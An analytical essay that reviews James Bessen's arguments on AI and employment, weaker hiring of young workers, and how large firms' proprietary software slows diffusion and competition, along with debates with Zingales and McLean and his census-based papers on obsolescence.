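AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Bessen's 2023 remark that it was difficult for AI even to help with less routine work is out of date, at least for programming. His broader premise, that people keep part of the job, holds up better, because someone still has to decide what the software should do and answer for the result. But in his model the number of jobs depends on how much work people keep, and long tasks were a large part of what they kept.

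Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did in his time. This is a thought experiment, with almost no data. If he is right, automation at the council would still be partial, but the council would need to produce three and a half times as much to keep 35 people busy. Cotton mills found buyers for much larger increases. A president seems unlikely to want that much more economic advice, though Furman distinguishes what the council used to do from what it might choose to do in future.

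Firms also don't automate everything they could. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that they will hand work to AI only when it costs less than a person, even if AI has been shown to do the work. This is a good reason to expect job losses to lag well behind AI's abilities, but it protects workers less over time because the cost of using AI for a given task can fall.

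Most economists still expect something closer to Bessen's forecast than to Vinge's. In a survey that the Oman Observer covered in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most expected AI to speed up growth slightly over the next five and 25 years, without a sharp break from the past. If AI progressed rapidly, which they thought unlikely but plausible, they expected millions of jobs to disappear.

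### Whether beginners can still learn on the job

Bessen's solution to the wage problem depends on people getting jobs in which they can learn. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, using records from the payroll company ADP, have found signs that such jobs are becoming scarcer. According to Reason (2025), they reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 6 percent since late 2022. The November version of their paper, according to HSJ Chronicle (2026), found a 16 percent decline relative to other workers for that age group in the most exposed occupations, after allowing for other influences on each firm's hiring. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6 percent is a fall in the number employed. More experienced people in the same occupations saw no such decline.

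Other evidence points to weaker hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, and human resources executives say AI's effects appear more in avoided hiring and merged roles.

The timing raises doubts about AI's part in this. In research reviewed by Brookings, Iscenko and Millet find that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Starting the comparison in 2022 may also mislead. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that technology firms made record profits during the pandemic, when everyone was online, and may since have been readjusting. That could explain what happened to young programmers, but less easily what happened to young workers in other jobs exposed to AI.

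Several studies find that AI has had little or no effect on the workforce as a whole. *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (Urwin, 2025) summarises a Yale and Brookings study which found that AI had had little effect on American jobs so far, and tariffs, immigration policy and the number of graduates may matter more. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites Danish government records showing essentially no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. It also cites a January 2026 survey, covering nearly 36 percent of American workers, that found no drop in job openings.

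These results are more compatible with Stanford's than they seem. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the government's monthly household survey, which includes too few people to follow one age group in one set of occupations. One of the Stanford researchers explained in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that he had also expected to find almost no effect, partly because of that survey. An average over workers of all ages can stay level while firms hire fewer beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the Stanford work, says in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) that there is "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", but he expects effects on entry-level jobs. The evidence so far supports Bessen on the total number of jobs but casts some doubt on his hopes for learning at work, though how much AI has reduced the hiring of beginners is unsettled.

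AI might also make beginners easier to train. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that less experienced workers tend to gain the most from AI tools. But people need a job before an employer can give them the tools, and doing a task better with AI's help is different from learning to do it. If AI lets a novice match a veteran, it also lowers the value of experience, and Bessen expects experience to raise people's pay.

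Furman worries about people who used to learn by doing work that AI could now take over. Bessen's remedies face the same problem, because a college can offer a work-study place only if an employer provides one, and a certificate of experience doesn't help someone who can't get experience. In the mills, even a slow beginner produced some cloth, which helped to pay for her training. If AI does a beginner's work for less than a beginner's wage, most of that wage becomes a training cost, and Bessen observed in 2015 that employers are reluctant to pay for training when workers may leave.

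## Why he says large firms' software slows competition

Workers' pay depends on their employer's technology as well as their own skill. Bessen (2021) reported in *Unlocking Frontier Technology* that the firms using information technology (IT) most heavily pay 17 percent more than the lightest users for the same non-IT jobs. He argued that only a minority of workers gain because only a few firms in each industry have the best systems.

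*The New Goliaths* explains why he thinks other firms don't catch up. He summarised the argument for MIT Technology Review in *How big technology systems are slowing innovation* (2022). That August he discussed it with the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean in *Does Software Actually Slow Innovation?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't. He gave an interview to New Books in Science, Technology, and Society in September.

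The book is about proprietary software, by which Bessen means a system of code, data and organisation that a firm builds for its own operations and does not sell. Bessen blamed his own choice of words when Zingales complained that he said too little about data.

### How complexity keeps rivals out

For much of the twentieth century, large firms cut costs by standardising. A chain store carried the same limited range in every branch, and a car factory built huge numbers of the same model. Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, argues that software has loosened the trade-off between scale and variety because it is modular. Programmers can add a feature or a product line without rebuilding the rest of the system.

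His main example is Walmart, whose systems manage more than 100,000 items per store, adjust the stock as demand changes and organise deliveries. Bessen says these systems let Walmart beat Sears and Kmart. Big banks similarly use customers' transaction records to tailor credit card offers.

Complexity also makes these systems hard to copy, and their owners have little reason to license them. General Motors introduced the automatic transmission in 1940 and licensed it to rivals, including Ford. By the early 1950s all the major carmakers offered one. Bessen told Capitalisn't that GM lost some sales to Ford's Lincoln, but the market grew enough to make the licence worthwhile. He thinks Walmart's position is different because if it licensed its systems to Sears, the two chains would compete harder and might both earn less.

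Technology also spreads when people change jobs. Engineers who left Fairchild Semiconductor from the 1960s on founded dozens of chip companies. Bessen thinks noncompete agreements, stronger trade-secret law and high pay at leading firms have made such moves rarer. This slows diffusion, the spread of a technology and the knowledge of how to use it from leading firms to others.

A small retailer with a better idea then grows slowly because it can't match Walmart's selection. In *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*, an essay adapted from the book, Bessen reports that firms have grown half as fast since 2000 as equally productive firms did in the 1980s and 1990s. The chance that one of an industry's four largest firms drops out of the top four within four years has fallen from over 20 percent to around 10 percent.

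The essay opens with Nuance, a speech-recognition company whose technology Apple used for Siri. Nuance's sales grew 27 percent a year for almost a decade, then stalled around 2014 as Apple, Amazon and Google invested in their own systems. Amazon came to employ over 10,000 engineers on its Alexa products, more than ten times Nuance's core research staff at its peak. The case supports Bessen's point that data and a large customer base matter. It is awkward for his claim about diffusion, because several companies developed their own versions of Nuance's main product, although those companies were already huge.

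A critical reviewer of *The New Goliaths* in the New York Journal of Books objects that such barriers are as old as mass production. Once GM, Ford and Chrysler dominated the American car market, almost nobody entered it until Japanese and German firms arrived. But Bessen says the turnover of leading firms was rising until about 2000 and then halved, and the mere existence of expensive factories can't explain that change.

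### The figures and the question of cause

Zingales wanted listeners to remember the book's comparison of American labour productivity growth, which was 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and has been 1.4 percent a year since. Output per worker doubles in about 26 years at the faster rate and 50 at the slower one.

McLean added that investment in proprietary software had grown 74 percent, to $239 billion, over the decade to 2019. Bessen's other publications give similar totals, with $234 billion for 2019 in his 2021 report, about $240 billion a year in the 2023 article, and $250 billion in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020). McLean also said that the *stock* of self-developed software at the top four firms had risen eightfold, whereas Bessen writes in his essay that their *investment* in it has risen that much since 2000. A stock builds up over years and loses value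 with age, so it doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate as investment. Both claims imply that the leaders pulled well ahead of the firms just below them.

Bessen dates the decline in turnover among leading firms to about 2000, but productivity grew quickly for another seven years, which is a problem for his argument. He could reply that slower growth among young firms takes years to show up in national figures.

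On the figures Bessen cites, the effect of software is also too small to be the main cause of slow productivity growth. His essay cites Census Bureau researchers who attribute perhaps as much as a third of the productivity slowdown to the slower growth of productive firms. If that share applies to the fall from 2.7 to 1.4 percent, it comes to about 0.4 of the 1.3 percentage points. Software can explain only part of that, since Bessen also mentions the difficulty start-ups have in hiring.

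Bessen's strongest causal evidence is about market share. In *Information Technology & Industry Concentration* (2017), and in the version he published in 2020, he used instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that changes how much IT an industry uses but should not affect its concentration in any other way. If concentration changes with that factor, IT is probably the cause. He concluded that proprietary systems accounted for most of the rise in concentration.

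The evidence that software holds back smaller rivals is weaker, and it doesn't fully support the words "Kill Innovation" in the book's subtitle. In the 2023 article, Bessen calls that link a correlation and uses "plausibly causal" only for the link between software and the dominance of large firms. The correlation could have another explanation. For example, as an industry matures, its leaders might spend more on software while newcomers find fewer openings.

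### Software and regulators

Bessen also argues that software helps companies evade regulation. In his 2021 report, he describes how researchers at West Virginia University tested a diesel Volkswagen on real roads and measured twenty times the nitrogen oxides it emitted in the official test. The engine's software detected when the car was being tested and cut the emissions. Regulators suspected this but couldn't prove it without the code. Copyright law barred anyone from reading the code without the manufacturer's permission, so researchers had to get an exemption from the Librarian of Congress. Volkswagen eventually recalled 11 million vehicles.

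His other main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies used software models to judge the risk of bonds that bundled subprime mortgages. Financial institutions learned to game the models and obtained low-risk ratings for bonds that would lose heavily if house prices fell. Banks' own risk models then further hid the danger from regulators and bank executives. In 2007 Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate he saw no more than $100 billion of losses in subprime mortgages. By November 2009 the International Monetary Fund estimated that big American and European banks had lost over a trillion dollars on toxic assets and bad loans.

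The Volkswagen and mortgage-model cases show that software can hide things from regulators, but they have little to do with the systems that keep competitors out. Volkswagen altered its engine code, and Bessen told Capitalisn't that about a dozen companies were faking their diesel emissions. The mortgage models relied on a wrong assumption about house prices, a mistake an analyst could make on paper. Bessen wants regulators to have more technical staff and access to code and data. That would have helped prove the case against Volkswagen, but in 2007 it would have helped only if someone had also questioned the house-price assumption.

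### From lobbying to software

In 2016 Bessen gave a different explanation for the success of large firms. He told ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about competition, that the rise in corporate profits since 2000 had more to do with political rents, the extra profits that firms gain by influencing rules or exploiting them. He had expected unmeasured investment in technology to explain the rise, but said, "I was wrong in my prior opinion."

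*Accounting for Rising Corporate Profits* (Bessen 2016) finds that regulation and campaign contributions accounted for about half of the rise in operating margins since 1990. Most of the effect outside finance came from five industries, including pharmaceuticals and utilities. Bessen measured regulation partly by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. He gives the example of a law Congress passed in 1992 to lower cable television prices. Regulators expected prices to fall by 10 percent, but the cable companies rearranged their channel bundles, prices didn't fall, and the companies' market value rose. Harvard Business Review published his argument as "Lobbyists Are Behind the Rise in Corporate Profits".

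His emphasis soon shifted. In the November 2016 revision of the paper, Bessen attributed a substantial part of the increase to both political factors and intangible investment (spending on assets such as research and software). A year later he gave IT systems a major role in both concentration and rising profit margins. In ProMarket's *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (2022), he listed lobbying among the theories that could not explain why large firms had become harder to displace.

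He had partly changed the question, from why profits rose to why leading firms stay in the lead, and lobbying could matter more for profits than for staying in the lead. But he also changed his account of what firms were spending. In 2016 he said that technology spending had fallen in relative terms since 2000, while in the later essay he says that the leaders' "investment spree" in proprietary systems began at about that time. The earlier study counted IT among administrative costs, so it may have missed much of the software that firms wrote for themselves.

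The economist Thomas Philippon defends an account closer to Bessen's original one. According to BloombergQuint's *Capitalism in Trouble When Companies Drain Value From Economy*, he and Germán Gutiérrez found that lobbying in an industry is associated with more regulation, higher profits and fewer new firms, although two other economists reached a contrary result in 2018. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) reports that Philippon also largely dismisses the idea that intangible capital is inflating profits. He and Bessen differ most clearly on start-ups. Philippon's account implies that too few firms enter, while Bessen says that plenty still enter but then grow too slowly. The healthy number of new technology firms supports Bessen's view, but regulation could also slow a firm's growth after it enters.

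Others blame weak antitrust enforcement for letting large firms buy their rivals. Bessen replies that dominant firms have made acquisitions at a lower rate since the late 1990s. This is good evidence against the claim that they grew mainly through takeovers, but the rate doesn't show how much each deal harmed competition. Buying one promising rival may do more harm than many routine purchases.

### Whether to make firms share

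Bessen prefers unbundling to breaking up large firms, because he thinks their systems benefit customers and only large firms can build them. Unbundling means that a firm separately sells or licenses a capability it had kept inside its own products or operations. Amazon had developed computing infrastructure to handle enormous numbers of orders, and in 2006 it began renting this out as Amazon Web Services. IBM used to include software with its computers at no extra charge. Under antitrust pressure, it started selling the two separately in 1969, and an independent software industry grew up. Both companies profited from unbundling.

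In BU Today's *School of Law Expert*, Bessen said governments should "encourage or compel" large firms to share parts of their systems and data. He wants American banks, for instance, to let customers pass their transaction records to rival services, as the European Union has required since 2018.

Zingales thought this was too timid. "You should force the hell out of them," he said on Capitalisn't after Bessen's interview. Bessen himself said that IBM's executives had studied unbundling but didn't act until the government pushed them. Zingales also pointed out that a firm has no reason to open up voluntarily unless lower prices bring in enough extra business. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which also determines whether automation adds jobs.

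Zingales also called Bessen "way too kind to platforms". He argued that small firms benefit when Amazon opens its services, but that eventually everyone will depend on Amazon and it will charge them accordingly. He compared this to jumping from the 50th floor and saying that the first 49 were great.

McLean defended Bessen's caution. She said he had not started out as a critic of software, and she found his diagnosis more compelling than his solutions. A firm's power may come from its data in one industry and its code in another, so a single rule could let companies share something minor and claim to have solved the problem. Zingales answered that this was an argument for antitrust over regulation, because antitrust can fit each case.

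Bessen and Zingales are closer than the exchange suggests. Bessen accepts some compulsion, and his 2021 report cites studies in which compulsory licensing of patents helped innovation overall. They differ mainly over firms that would lose by sharing their systems, and on these firms Bessen's reasoning supports Zingales. If licensing its systems to Sears would have cut Walmart's profits, encouragement would not have been enough. Amazon had less to lose by sharing because most of the businesses that rent its computers don't compete with its shop.

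*Software Ownership is Killing Innovation* (2022), on the patent website IPWatchdog, asks whether uncertain patent rights are the real obstacle, and criticises large technology companies for refusing to license inventions or pay for other people's. Bessen doubts that stronger property rights would help when so little technology is spreading.

Zingales also asked Bessen about his research funding. Bessen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists gifts from the Charles Koch Foundation between 2017 and 2020 and from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in 2018, and a faculty award from IBM in 2017. Bessen replied that he didn't think the funding had affected the research "significantly", that it came with no direct strings, and that one funder no longer spoke to him. He thought it more likely that organisations fund the kind of research they already like.

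His answer is candid, and it describes how money can influence a field without changing any one result. His conclusions don't clearly suit a company like Google, since he blames large firms' technology for slower innovation but opposes breaking them up. His more recent research with census data, which had a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, reaches broadly similar conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring.

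### What the census papers add

In 2025, the Census Bureau issued two of Bessen's working papers, both using its confidential records on individual firms. An earlier version of one, *The Intangible Divide* (Bessen and Wang, 2024), found that software prices fell 16 percent between 2008 and 2018. Over that period, the 250 biggest spenders raised their software investment by 48 percent, while all other firms raised theirs by only 6 percent. In a typical year, more than nine in ten firms reported no investment in research and development (R&D) or in software.

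Bessen and Wang ask why cheaper software didn't lead more firms to invest, and their answer is obsolescence. Suppose a new product earns a profit of *π* a year at first, the profit shrinks at a rate *δ* as rivals improve their products, and the interest rate is *r*. The product is then worth

*π* / (*r* + *δ*)

A profit of $100 a year is worth $500 when the interest rate is 5 percent and obsolescence is 15 percent a year. If heavy spending by a large rival raises obsolescence to 35 percent, the value falls to $250. A small firm may then stop investing even though software has become cheaper.

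Their example is Dollar General, a chain of small shops that stock 10,000 to 12,000 products each, compared with 140,000 in a Walmart Supercenter. From 2013 to 2018, Dollar General advertised online for 18 software developers, while Walmart advertised for 4,131. Dollar General would gain little from adding products that Walmart already sells cheaply, so it competes by being nearer to its customers.

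Across the economy, a large increase in rivals' investment (one standard deviation) is associated with a fall of about half in a small firm's own investment. For R&D, Bessen and Wang used changes in tax credits to separate the effect of rivals' spending from that of other industry conditions, and they call the effect plausibly causal. They had no such test for software, so their software finding, the part of the research closest to *The New Goliaths*, is still a correlation.

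The software figures also cover only what firms record as a long-term investment, which leaves out much of what they buy as a service. A shop that rents all its software through the cloud can therefore count as investing nothing, although Bessen recommends this kind of access. When Bessen and Wang include software that firms treat as a running cost, the top 250 firms are less dominant. Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang report in *The Intangible Gap* that smaller American firms invest disproportionately in intangibles and that the gap has tripled since the 1980s. The two teams may be measuring different firms and assets, but their disagreement makes it unsafe to treat the divide between large and small firms as settled.

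The obsolescence argument also complicates Bessen's remedy. In the book, small firms fall behind because they can't get the technology, whereas in the newer research some don't invest because it wouldn't be profitable. A licence for Walmart's software would cut Dollar General's costs, but Walmart would still be selling the same products.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, apply the idea to American manufacturing. If R&D loses 15 percent of its value each year, a common assumption, its annual return rose from 8.8 percent in 1977–1991 to 23.5 percent in 2008–2018. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell, so neither can explain the increase. They infer that rivals' innovations now make a firm's research obsolete sooner. Firms get more out of each dollar of research, but more of that research goes into replacing existing products, and national productivity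 benefits less than the firms do. Patent records offer some support, since other economists find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that the average number of patents per unit of research input is increasing.

Faster obsolescence seems to conflict with Bessen's claim that industry leaders have become harder to displace. Both can be true if the leaders cause much of the obsolescence, and Ando and colleagues do find that R&D raises productivity more at firms with the largest market shares than at young or small ones. But they infer that obsolescence is rising partly by ruling out other explanations, and their data leave out retailing and banking, where Bessen finds his best-known examples.

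Bessen has applied the argument to AI only briefly. He told Capitalisn't that some AI software is open source, but that the data or the organisation around it can still make a system proprietary. In 2023 he listed AI among the elements that together make large firms' systems hard to imitate. A small retailer can now rent a capable AI model, much as it rents computing from Amazon, but by his reasoning it would still lack Walmart's sales records and an organisation built to use them.
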